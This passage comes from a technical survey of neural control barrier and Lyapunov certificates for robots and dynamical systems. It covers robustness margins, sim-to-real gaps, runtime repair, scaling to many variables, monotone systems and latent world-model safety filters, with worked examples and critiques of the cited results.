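A controller that acts only at sampling instants has a similar problem, even with perfect sensors, because the state keeps changing during the time τ between decisions. If the state moves at a speed of at most F, it is never further than Fτ from the state the controller used to choose the input. The same bound therefore applies with ε = Fτ, and halving the sampling interval halves the possible loss. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) analyses this problem using input-to-state safety.

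Sampling also limits how far a designer can reduce the loss −Lδ/α by raising α. Consider dx/dt = u with h = x, and suppose the supervised controller always commands the fastest possible move left. The filter then outputs u = −αx. If α = 10 per second and the filter updates u every 0.2 seconds, a system that starts at x = 1 moves left at speed 10 for 0.2 seconds and ends at −1. A continuous controller would approach 0 without crossing it. In this system, the sampled controller stays safe only if ατ is at most 1.

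### Certificates with a margin for error

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, build the margin into training. Their certificate V works in discrete time and proves that a system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. V is at most 1 at the starting states, higher than 1 on the unsafe states, and falls by at least ε at each step until the system reaches the goal. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, an error of size δ in the next state raises V there by at most Lδ. V still falls as long as

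δ < ε/L

Multiplying V by a constant scales ε and L by the same factor, so only their ratio matters. Training has to make V fall steeply along trajectories without making it steep in other directions.

They compare three ways to train the certificate V to tolerate prediction errors of up to δ. The first uses a gradient attack to search for the worst next state within δ of the predicted one, and trains V to fall even there. The second requires V to fall by an extra Lδ at every sampled state, where L bounds how fast V changes between nearby states. The third limits L for the whole network through the size of its weight matrices, and searches for the smallest limit at which training still succeeds. After training, the verifier Marabou finds the largest error for which the robust condition provably holds at every state. This check is necessary because V jumps at the edges of the goal and the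 unsafe set, where the bound L does not apply.

The table gives errors per state variable and per step. Success means reaching the goal safely within 200 steps while an attacker chooses the error.

| Training | Pendulum: proved error | Pendulum: success at 0.01 | Docking: proved error | Docking: success at 0.03 | Docking: success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
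| Gradient attack | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |
| Extra decrease at samples | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Limit on L | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |

For the pendulum, the error covered by the proof rises by 460 percent. Wang, Wu and Singh report this as an improvement of up to 4.6 times, though the new value is 5.6 times the old one. For a spacecraft docking in two dimensions, the increase is 83 percent. Training against attacks works well at the error size used in training, but at 0.05 it does worse than standard training. Under random errors of 0.05, all the controllers succeeded every time, including the standard ones, so tests with random noise would not have shown any difference between them.

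The guarantee is proven and has no preset time limit, but it ends when the system reaches the goal, because V need not decrease there and nothing prevents the system from leaving again. The two test systems are small, with two and four state variables.

### Measuring the gap between model and simulator

A robust certificate needs a value for δ. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) measure it in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* by comparing a simple model with a detailed simulator. They run both from a grid of states and inputs and train a network γ(x, u) to lie above the difference between the two at every grid point. They add a margin to cover the points in between, based on how fast γ and the difference can change. A controller that works for every error up to γ plus this margin then also works in the simulator.

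In their example, a wheeled robot moves in a square at up to 1 m/s along each axis, with a new decision every 0.3 seconds. The learned gap for the first coordinate is at most 0.11 m. The margin adds about 0.20 m, mostly because the network's output may change steeply. Where the learned gap is largest, the two add up to 0.31 m, which is more than the 0.3 m the robot can move along that axis in one step, so a worst-case error could cancel any command. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half for two state variables and two inputs.

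Sangeerth and Jagtap present the result as a formal guarantee for all states. But they estimate from data how fast the difference changes, and Huang and colleagues show that data cannot confirm such a rate. The guarantee is therefore a proof only if the estimate is correct. It also covers only the simulator, not any further difference between the simulator and the physical robot.

Detailed simulators often also include random noise. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tested a controller from an earlier method that assumed a simulator without noise, and 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state ended in a collision. The paper's new method repeats each simulation many times and bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. This bound holds with a stated confidence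 that increases with the number of repetitions. Noise can still take an individual run further from the model than the average is.

The confidence is also less secure than it appears. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often an average is far from its true value. The proof applies it to one pair of state and input at a time, then treats the result as valid for all pairs at once. With 10,000 pairs, the standard way to get 99 percent confidence in all of them together is to allow each pair a failure probability of one in a million. By Chebyshev's inequality, this takes 10,000 times as many repetitions as 99 percent confidence in a single pair.

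### Moving a certificate to another system

Engineers often have a barrier function for a simple model, such as a point whose acceleration they can set freely, and want to use it on a real quadrotor. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, subtract a margin for the mismatch:

b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − φ(V)

Here b₁ is the barrier function of the simple model, x₂ is the quadrotor's state, and Π(x₂) is the closest state of the simple model. V measures the distance between the two states and must shrink over time. φ converts V into a margin. The more the quadrotor deviates from the simple model, the smaller its safe set becomes.

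The margin has to be large enough to make up for the remaining mismatch. Suppose V shrinks at a rate of at least c_V, the simple barrier may fall at a rate of at most c_b, and the mismatch lowers b₁ by at most c_r V per second. A margin φ(V) = mV is then sufficient if

m(c_V − c_b) ≥ c_r

The quadrotor must correct its deviation faster than the barrier allows it to approach an obstacle. For c_V = 5, c_b = 1 and c_r = 2, a margin of 0.5V is enough, so a deviation of V = 0.4 reduces the barrier by 0.2.

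Bousias and colleagues prove that b₂ is a valid barrier function and apply it to a quadrotor flying through a cluttered space. But the proof has a gap, because it assumes that the simple model satisfies its barrier condition under every input, while a control barrier function guarantees only that some input satisfies it. The transfer is therefore safe only if the quadrotor always has an allowed input that corresponds to a safe one in the simple model. A quadrotor that must turn before it can brake may not have such an input.

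### Learning the error while the system runs

A fixed margin has to cover the worst conditions the designers expect, so it reduces the usable space even on a calm day. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the model error in flight. A small network learns the difference between the model and the observed motion. A second process, called conformal prediction, compares the network's recent predictions with new measurements and computes a bound D that covers a chosen share of the errors, giving more weight to recent ones. The safety filter then solves its optimization problem 100 times per second for the worst error within D of the network's prediction.

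They simulated a robot whose planned path ran inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to keep it outside at all times. An unknown force alternately pulled the robot towards the obstacle and pushed it away. D had to cover 60 percent of the errors. The next table gives averages over ten trials.

| Controller | Time in the unsafe set | Average distance from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learning | 0% | 1.59 m |
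| Three earlier adaptive barriers | 42.5–46.7% | 0.11–0.33 m |
| Neural barrier, approximate D | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Neural barrier, D from the theorem | 0% | 2.62 m |

The approximate version performs well, but it estimates the true error from differences between successive states, so its guarantee is weaker. The theorem avoids this approximation but requires limits on how fast the true error and the trajectory can change. Its D is so large that the robot stays further away than with no learning.

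The confidence level also applies to the model error at one moment, not to a whole flight. Pan and colleagues raised the target to 90 percent for their experiment with a 38-gram quadrotor in a 7.6 m/s wind. If misses were independent between control steps, the probability of covering all 100 errors in one second would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. A miss rarely causes a collision, because the filter assumes the worst case within D and the real error is usually milder. But the theorem doesn't show that 90 percent of flights are safe, let alone flights of unlimited length. In the simulations, the approximate D covered between 57 and 82 percent of the errors, sometimes slightly less than the target set for them.

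### Monitoring and repair

If no model is available, a computer can still check the certificate at the states the system visits. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) do this for a trained controller and barrier function in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*. Their monitor records a state whenever the system is unsafe, the barrier is negative or the barrier falls too fast. They then retrain both networks on the recorded states. Because the monitor also checks the barrier, it can flag a state before an accident. A second monitor estimates how much time remains before a violation and warns when that time is too short.

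The monitor estimates dB/dt from the change in B between two observations a time Δt apart. The error of this estimate is proportional to Δt, so the monitor can misjudge a state where the condition barely holds or barely fails.

The main test was a delivery drone with eight state variables flying among 1,024 others.

| | Before repair | Retrained on unsafe states only | Retrained on all violations |
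|---|---|---|---|
| Time outside the unsafe set | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% |
| Time with a nonnegative barrier | 87.03% | not measured | 100% |
| Time in which the barrier's rate condition held | 45.38% | not measured | 90.66% |

In a two-minute flight, the drone spent about seven seconds in the unsafe set before the repair and one second after it. The monitor that predicts violations slightly further increased how often the certificate condition held, to 91.67 percent of the time. Since the condition still fails about 9 percent of the time, the repaired function is not a valid certificate. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee and could in principle make a controller worse, although they never observed this. They recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90 percent of the time.

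## Systems with many state variables

A grid with 100 points per variable has 10⁴ points for two state variables and 10²⁴ for twelve, the number in a full quadrotor model. A computer that checked a billion points per second would need about 32 million years for the larger grid. Good verifiers skip most of this work, but verification times reported by Wei and colleagues still rose from minutes for a system with six variables to hours for one with eight.

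No cleverer algorithm can remove the problem in general, as Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake (2012), in *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, prove. One of their ten problems asks whether the unit ball is invariant when the dynamics are cubic polynomials. They take a polynomial p in which every term has degree four and let the state move downhill on it, dx/dt = −∇p(x). For such a polynomial x·∇p = 4p, so the squared distance from the centre changes at the rate

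d‖x‖²/dt = −2x·∇p(x) = −8p(x)

The ball is therefore invariant exactly when p is never negative. For example, if p = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂², then p(1, 1) = −1, so a state on the diagonal moves outwards and leaves the ball. Deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do it for every p in time polynomial in the size of the input. The input is small, since a polynomial of this kind in twelve variables has only 1,365 coefficients. The problem stays hard even when the coefficients are small.

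### Existence, training and checking

In the ball example, the certificate ‖x‖² − 1 is a short formula that needs no training, so the only difficulty is checking it.

Finding a certificate can be hard too, even within a small family of functions. A quadratic Lyapunov function of twelve variables has only 78 coefficients, but Ahmadi and colleagues show that deciding whether any quadratic Lyapunov function works near the target is NP-hard for cubic dynamics. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) also shows that deciding whether a given ball lies in the region of attraction is NP-hard.

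A third difficulty is that a compact certificate may not exist. The converse theorems in the first section guarantee a certificate for robustly safe systems, but they do not bound the size of the network needed to represent it.

These results concern the worst case, and many large systems are much easier. For example, a thousand cars, each driving toward its own wall, have 2,000 state variables in total. The smallest of the thousand values d − v²/(2b) is a valid barrier function, and verifying it takes a thousand separate checks with two variables each. The methods below all either need some structure of this kind or provide less than a proof.

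### Certificates for parts of a network

Cars in a convoy affect each other, so separate proofs are not enough. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle or robot i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which depends only on that robot's state. Its rate of change may depend on the neighbours' functions:

dVᵢ/dt ≤ Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ

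The sum covers robot i and its current neighbours. The numbers λᵢⱼ form a matrix whose off-diagonal entries must be nonnegative and whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts.

Suppose two robots satisfy dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂. Adding the inequalities gives d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(V₁ + V₂), so both robots converge to their targets. While V₂ is more than twice V₁, the first robot may still move away from its target to make room for the second, which has further to go. If both coupling coefficients were 3 instead of 1, the sum could grow and the proof would fail.

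The set of neighbours can change over time. Because every Vⱼ and every off-diagonal entry is nonnegative, removing a neighbour cannot raise the right side, so the bound from the full matrix still holds for any smaller set of neighbours.

The barrier functions work similarly. Each hᵢ depends on a robot and its neighbours and must satisfy dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ, where the off-diagonal μᵢⱼ are again nonnegative. When hᵢ reaches zero and every other hⱼ is nonnegative, the right side is nonnegative, so hᵢ cannot fall further. This argument holds only if hᵢ changes continuously when a neighbour comes into range, because a jump could take it from positive to negative without reaching zero.

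Each check involves one robot and a limited number of neighbours, so its size does not depend on the size of the network. If each robot has four state variables and two neighbours, each check covers 12 variables. Zhou and colleagues also transfer controllers and certificates from a small system to a larger one built from the same local pieces. They test this in simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons.

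However, the larger network's own matrix must still have the right eigenvalues. Extending the two robots above to a chain of 100 with the same coefficients lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence from 1 to about 0.001. If the chain closes into a ring, one eigenvalue is zero and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### Certificates in sequence

A certificate can also be split into parts that cover successive stages of the system's path. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for a spacecraft that docks with another in two dimensions while obeying a speed limit that decreases as it approaches. The certificates are functions whose values fall by at least ε at each step until the system reaches its goal.

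The method first trains a controller and certificate for a small starting region around the dock. The set that this certificate proves safe then becomes the goal of the next controller, which starts from a larger region. At run time, the spacecraft starts with the outermost controller it needs and switches to the next one inwards each time it enters that controller's proven set. Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so the whole trip does too.

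They also fix the value of V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe set, so the network only has to learn V for the states in between. The table shows how large a starting region they could verify, as a distance from the dock along each axis. They allowed 12 hours for each attempt at a single certificate.

| Method | Largest verified region |
|---|---|
| Single certificate | 1 m, in one of five attempts |
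| Single certificate with fixed values | 3 m |
| Five certificates in sequence | 11 m, in about 5.7 hours |

The chain covers about 13 times the area of the best single certificate, but every stage still has to cover all four variables. Mandal and colleagues choose the intermediate regions themselves and have no general rule for doing so.

They also require V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, roughly the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, so rounding could matter. If V ranges from 1 at the start to the −10 they assign to the goal, this decrease alone guarantees docking only within 110 million steps. In simulations of controllers trained without certificates, most designs docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

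### Swarms of a thousand agents

The largest systems in this literature are swarms. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one barrier function that every agent applies to itself and the agents within its sensing range. The function is a graph neural network, which accepts any number of neighbours. Training used 8 agents and tests used more than 1,000.

They prove that a single valid function of this kind keeps a swarm of any size safe. Each agent only has to react to what is within range, so enlarging the swarm adds more copies of the same local condition. The theorem assumes that agents can sense far enough to react in time. For instance, two cars approaching head-on that each need 10 m to stop must detect each other when they are at least 20 m apart.

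Whether the trained network satisfies the theorem's condition is a different matter, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call it a "candidate". The evidence for it comes from experiments:

- In crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, the success rate was over 95 percent, compared with about 20 percent for their previous version.
- In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, it was over 55 percent, compared with less than 10 percent.
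- Against the best hand-designed barrier, the new method did up to 20 percent better with up to 256 agents. Against reinforcement learning, it did up to 40 percent better with 1,024.

They also flew small swarms of real drones, including eight that swapped places. Zhang (2023) describes the previous version in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*. That version was trained with 16 agents and kept a success rate above 50 percent with more than 1,000 agents.

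In Zhang's tests, an agent succeeds if it arrives without colliding, so some of the failures may be agents that stayed safe but got stuck. Still, the success rates were measured over a limited time. Dawson and colleagues describe an earlier learned controller for more than 1,000 agents as "provably safe", which fits the theorem about valid barriers. But Mandal and colleagues place learned barriers for multi-agent control among the methods that cannot guarantee their certificates are valid, and Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to graph barriers.

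Verifying such a network would be hard even for one agent. If the sensing range is ten times an agent's radius, roughly 100 neighbours can fit within range on a plane without touching. With four state variables each, the local condition then involves about 400 variables. In Zhou and colleagues' system, limited communication bandwidth restricts each agent to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, which avoids this growth.

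### A bound on the share of bad starts

Simulations can support a precise claim if the starting states are random. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, draw N starting states from a probability distribution, record the trajectories up to a time T and train a barrier function B on them. B must be at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and along each trajectory it must satisfy

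dB/dt < (b_U − b_I)/T

where b_U is the lowest value of B on the unsafe set and b_I the highest on the starting set. B may rise, but in time T it rises by less than b_U − b_I, so the system cannot become unsafe before T. Nothing follows about later times.

The method then calculates an upper bound on the share ε of starting states whose trajectories violate these conditions. The bound depends on how many of the N trajectories were needed to produce B. If the training algorithm would have produced the same function from only ten of them, the others serve much like new test data. The formula for the bound does not include the number of state variables. An additional margin accounts for what happens between the recorded moments.

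For a jet engine model with two variables, Rickard and colleagues' method used 1,000 trajectories and about six minutes of computing to obtain ε = 1.5 percent with 99 percent confidence. Nejati and colleagues claim safety for every starting state with the same confidence, but their earlier method needed 257,149 samples and 85 minutes. For a system with four variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples. Their own method used 100 samples and gave ε = 21 percent with 99.999 percent confidence.

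If only safety up to time T matters, plain testing gives a tighter limit on the share of unsafe starting states in both examples. In the first, if more than 0.46 percent of starting states were unsafe, the chance that 1,000 random runs would all stay safe would be below 0.9954¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. So 1,000 safe runs give a limit of 0.46 percent with 99 percent confidence. For the second example, 100 safe runs give a limit of 11 percent. The trained function gives a weaker limit because it was fitted to the same data that support the claim, but it can be reused, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use it for designing controllers. Both limits apply only to starting states drawn from the distribution that supplied the samples, not to states chosen by an opponent, who could pick an unsafe one.

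### Systems that preserve order

Alavi and colleagues keep the full guarantee and instead restrict the kind of system. They write x ≤ y if every entry of the state x is at most the corresponding entry of y. A system is monotone if a larger state and a larger input always lead to a larger next state:

if x ≤ y and u ≤ v, then f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v)

Traffic on a motorway is an example. When a segment has more cars, more of them move into the next segment and fewer can enter from behind, so extra cars never lower the density anywhere at any later time. The model used by Alavi and colleagues has 1,000 road segments. Each segment starts with a density of at most 5, up to 7.5 units of traffic enter the first segment per unit of time, and the road is unsafe if the density of any segment exceeds 40.

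Computing one step of the model is enough to prove this road safe. If every density is 20 and the inflow is at its maximum, about 11.3 units of traffic flow between neighbouring segments and only 7.5 enter, so the density in the first segment falls to 18.1 and the others stay at 20. Any state with all densities at or below 20 is no higher than this one in any segment, so its next state is no higher than the one just computed. Its densities therefore stay at or below 20, which makes the set of such states invariant. The certificate is the highest density minus 20, and the same calculation works for a million segments.

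The general method needs an upper-closed unsafe set, meaning that every state larger than an unsafe state is also unsafe. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate, one that never decreases as the state grows. Their proof takes all reachable states and adds every state that lies below one of them. The system cannot leave this enlarged set because the dynamics preserve order. If the system is safe, the set also contains no unsafe state, because any reachable state above an unsafe one would be unsafe too.

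They divide the state space into boxes, each with a lowest corner a and a highest corner b. For a one-step certificate B with threshold δ and no input, they require for every box that

if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(f(b)) ≤ δ

Checking the condition at the two corners a and b covers every state x in the box. If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(a) ≤ δ because a lies below x. The condition then gives B(f(b)) ≤ δ, and since f(x) lies below f(b), B(f(x)) ≤ δ too. A box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but the method uses only these two. It handles inputs and disturbances the same way.

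The dynamics can be unknown, because the method only needs a simulator that returns f(b) for any given corner b. As with the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, a training loss of zero is itself the proof.

Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of state variables n, provided that the number of boxes does not grow with n. That is a strong condition, since splitting every variable's range in half already gives 2ⁿ boxes. Their oscillator tests took n + 7 queries.

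| System | Variables | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Protein production along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |
| Oscillators on a power-grid network | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 min |

On a small version of the population model, the general-purpose tool Fossil took 47.5 seconds with two variables and did not finish within 12 hours with three. The monotone method took about 6 seconds with three variables and 10 seconds with 100.

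Training remained a separate obstacle. Alavi and colleagues designed a network that combines several maxima of the state variables. Two older monotone designs of about the same size produced no certificate within 12 hours on either the 2,000-variable population model or the traffic model.

The oscillator network is easier to control than its size suggests. Each oscillator has a phase, and the controller must keep all phases at or below π/8 when they start at or below π/16. Connected oscillators pull each other's phases together. If all phases equal π/8 and the inputs are zero, the phases stay constant. By monotonicity, every state below that one stays below it, so the largest phase minus π/8 is a certificate that can be written by hand. The largest state variable is also one of the features built into the neural network. The example shows that the software can handle 13,659 variables without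 access to the equations, but a harder problem of that size could need far more boxes.

The number of boxes can grow quickly even in two dimensions. For a road with two segments, a one-step certificate needed 103,000 boxes, while a certificate with a 100-step lookahead needed four and took 0.05 seconds. Most of the 103,000 boxes come from how the program splits the space. In this model, densities of 20 and 21 with the maximum inflow become 19.8 and 20.9 after one step, so the single box of densities up to 20 and 21 is invariant.

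The monotonicity assumption excludes predators and their prey, because the population model is monotone only if the species never harm each other. An upper-closed unsafe set can represent "too much traffic" or "too high a dose", but not a lane with an edge on both sides. The controller must also be monotone, so it may never lower an input when a state variable rises. In the example of the car and the wall, the state variables are closeness to the wall and speed. A controller that brakes harder as the car nears the wall lowers the acceleration input as closeness rises, so the method cannot use it.

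Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, the larger system may be unsafe even when the original is safe. For the rotating plane in the first section, for example, the usual embedding tracks an axis-aligned box around the state, and that box grows by a factor of √2 at every step.

Users also have to know in advance that the system is monotone, because no finite number of queries can confirm it, although two can be enough to refute it. The simulator must return exact results for any state, including some that the real system may never visit. The proof therefore applies to the simulator, and may not hold for the real system if the two differ.

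### Invariants in software and hardware

Programmers and chip designers have long used inductive invariants to prove safety without a time limit for systems with far more states. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) defines an inductive invariant as a statement about the state that meets the same three conditions as the loop invariant in the cruise control proof. The inequality B(x) ≤ 0 also meets them when B is a discrete-time barrier certificate.

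Suppose 1,000 computers share a printer, and only the one that holds a token may print. Each computer either has the token or doesn't, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The invariant is that exactly one computer holds the token. Each step only moves the token from its holder to another computer, so if the invariant holds before a step, it also holds after. This argument works for any number of computers. The machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has roughly 9,000 lines of C, relies on many invariants of this kind, though they are much harder to find and prove.

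Proving safety is hard in general for discrete systems too. Proofs about programs succeed because each step changes only a few variables, many identical parts follow the same rule, and a short logical statement can describe all of those parts at once. The values are exact, so the proofs need no margin for numerical error. Programmers can also rewrite code that is hard to verify.

A neural controller breaks this pattern because each of its outputs usually depends on every input. Limiting each robot to a few neighbours restores some of it. Zhou and Tripakis instead separate the network from its environment. They look for an intermediate statement, a "bridge", that follows from the invariant and the network's behaviour. The bridge and the environment's behaviour must then imply that the invariant still holds after the step. A neural network verifier checks the first implication, and a general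 logic solver checks the second.

In the paper's toy example, a counter must stay between 0 and 3, and the network's output either resets it to 0 or raises it by 1. A bridge that only lists the two possible outputs is too weak, because it allows the counter to go from 3 to 4. The bridge must match each count to its output. The algorithm builds such a bridge by splitting the candidate invariant into pieces wherever the check fails, and it can sometimes prove that the candidate is not an invariant.

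With this split, it settled every test in seconds for networks with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. Checking everything in one formula took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Controller size was therefore not the main obstacle. The user still has to supply the invariant, and in a system with many variables the number of pieces could grow as fast as the number of boxes in any other method.

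| Method | Largest system | Kind of guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local certificates (Zhou and colleagues) | Simulated robot teams and vehicle platoons | Proof without a time limit, once a verifier has checked every local condition | Few neighbours per agent; coupling weak enough for the matrix test |
| Certificates in sequence (Mandal and colleagues) | 4 variables | Proof that the system reaches its goal safely | Known dynamics; intermediate regions chosen by hand |
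| Graph barrier (Zhang and colleagues) | Over 1,000 agents | Measured success rates; proof only if the barrier is valid | Sufficient sensing range; all agents use the same controller |
| Statistical certificate (Rickard and colleagues) | 4 variables | At most 21% bad starts up to time T, with 99.999% confidence | New starts come from the sampled distribution |
| Monotone certificate (Alavi and colleagues) | 13,659 variables | Proof without a time limit | Order-preserving dynamics and controller; upper-closed unsafe set; exact simulator |
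| Invariant with a bridge (Zhou and Tripakis) | Controller with two layers of 1,024 neurons | Proof without a time limit | Invariant supplied by the user; known environment |
| Software invariants | seL4, roughly 9,000 lines of C | Proof without a time limit | Steps that change few variables; code written with proof in mind |

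## Barrier functions on camera images and language models

In the traffic model with 1,000 road segments, each variable had a known meaning and a simulator could compute the next state. But a robot that works from a camera may receive colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, each containing 196,608 numbers. No formula predicts how these numbers change when the robot lifts an open bag of sweets, and nobody can write down which pixel values mean that the sweets have spilled.

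Researchers fill each gap with a trained network:

- An encoder E compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers z, the latent state.
- A dynamics model f_z predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action. Researchers call the encoder and the dynamics model together a world model.
- A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people have labelled, is positive for acceptable latent states and negative for failures.
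- A barrier or value function separates the latent states from which the robot can still avoid failure from the doomed ones.

At run time, a safety filter encodes the current image, predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to, and replaces the action if that state's value is too low. The induction from the first section can work for latent states as for any others, but the physical robot is safe only if the latent states correspond closely enough to real ones.

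### When latent invariance implies real safety

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, give conditions for this. Let x be the true state, and let dx/dt = f(x) be the closed-loop system whose controller receives only E(x). By the chain rule, the latent state of the real system moves with velocity (∂E/∂x)f(x), where ∂E/∂x is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. The first condition is that the dynamics model gets this velocity right to within γ at every state the system may visit:

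‖(∂E/∂x)f(x) − f_z(E(x))‖ ≤ γ

Suppose h satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model with rate α, and its gradient has norm at most L. On the real system, h(E(x)) then changes at a rate of at least −αh(E(x)) − Lγ. This is the same inequality as for bounded model error, so a system that starts with h(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α stays at or above that level.

The second condition is that every latent state with h ≥ −Lγ/α must be safe, meaning that no unsafe real state is encoded to it. If a safe and an unsafe real state have the same encoding, both count as unsafe. An encoder that drops an important detail therefore shrinks the certified set, perhaps to nothing, but doesn't make the proof wrong.

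Many world models also include a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. The theorem does not use the decoder directly, so sharp reconstructions do not show that γ is small.

Lutkus and colleagues prove safety for two cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps three of the six state variables: the relative position and the controlled car's heading. The other car drives at constant speed in a known direction, and an unmodelled disturbance of at most 1 acts on the controlled car, so γ = 1. With h = distance − 5, L = 1 and α = 2, h can fall to −0.5, which corresponds to a distance of 4.5. The theorem requires a bounded set, and this one is unbounded, but the cars' limited speeds make up for that. Nothing in this example is trained, since the encoder and the barrier are both short formulas.

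Their second example does use trained networks. It compresses the four variables of a cart-pole to two and looks for a Lyapunov function V of the latent state that falls by 15 percent per step. From the estimates L = 25.6 and γ = 0.0183, they calculate that trajectories starting with V up to 6.7 end with V at or below about 3.1. They estimated these constants on a grid over a limited region and concede that the result is not rigorous. Even a proof would only partly establish the pole's position, because the two latent variables cannot determine all four original ones, and many cart-pole states have the same encoding as the target.

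In both examples the encoder receives the full state. Lutkus and colleagues leave camera images to future work, and a single image usually lacks information the proof needs, such as speed. Suppose an encoder reads the exact distance to a wall, 10 m, from one image. A tenth of a second later, a car approaching at 10 m/s is 9 m away and a car approaching at 1 m/s is 9.9 m away. Both cars started with the same latent state, so any prediction is off by at least 0.45 m for one of them. In the discrete-time version of the theorem, with L = 1 and α = 0.1 per step, this makes the safety margin Lγ/α at least 4.5 m. World models reduce the error by giving the networks earlier images or predictions as well. That memory becomes part of the state, and the error bound γ has to hold for every history the system can produce.

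### Stopping a robot from spilling sweets

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built the construction for robots but did not try to bound γ. Their latent safety filter is a safety value function trained on trajectories that the world model predicts, so training it requires no further trials on the robot.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid computation gives the correct answer. The filter received images and the car's heading, which the encoder turned into 544 numbers. It prevented a crash from 240 of the 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, compared with 246 for a value function trained on the true state. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a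 crash.

The harder tasks have no such reference solution. In simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. On real hardware, an arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. One of the two policies for that task had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often grasped the wrong end.

| Task | Runs per condition | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
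|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the block | 50 | 36% | 20% |
| Lifting the bag, poor policy | 15 | 11 runs | 4 runs |
| Lifting the bag, good policy | 15 | 1 run | 1 run |

Three of the four remaining spills with the poor policy involved a single sweet. An earlier method that estimates the risk of failure did worse on the blocks, toppling them in 28 percent of runs at one setting. A stricter setting reduced this to 22 percent, but the arm failed to finish the task in 70 percent of runs.

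The value function can predict a failure before the classifier detects it. In one recorded run, the value function was negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. But the world model can only predict kinds of failure that its data contain. For the bag, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and labelled the images by hand. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer.

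They write that the method lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The training equation also has weaknesses. It includes the discount, which can make a doomed state look safe, as the section on limited actuators explained. When the world model is random, the equation also averages over possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 1 with 90 percent probability and −0.5 otherwise, the average is 0.85. This is well above the threshold of 0.4 used for the blocks, even though the action fails one time in ten.

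A fixed classifier also ties the filter to one kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with an example image, and the filter avoids latent states that resemble it. A calibration step guarantees that the similarity test recognizes a chosen share of new failures if they resemble the calibration data. The guarantee doesn't cover the value function, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume to be small.

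### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier

These filters either leave an action alone or replace it entirely. A barrier filter would make only the smallest change needed for safety, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that standard training produces value functions unsuited to this.

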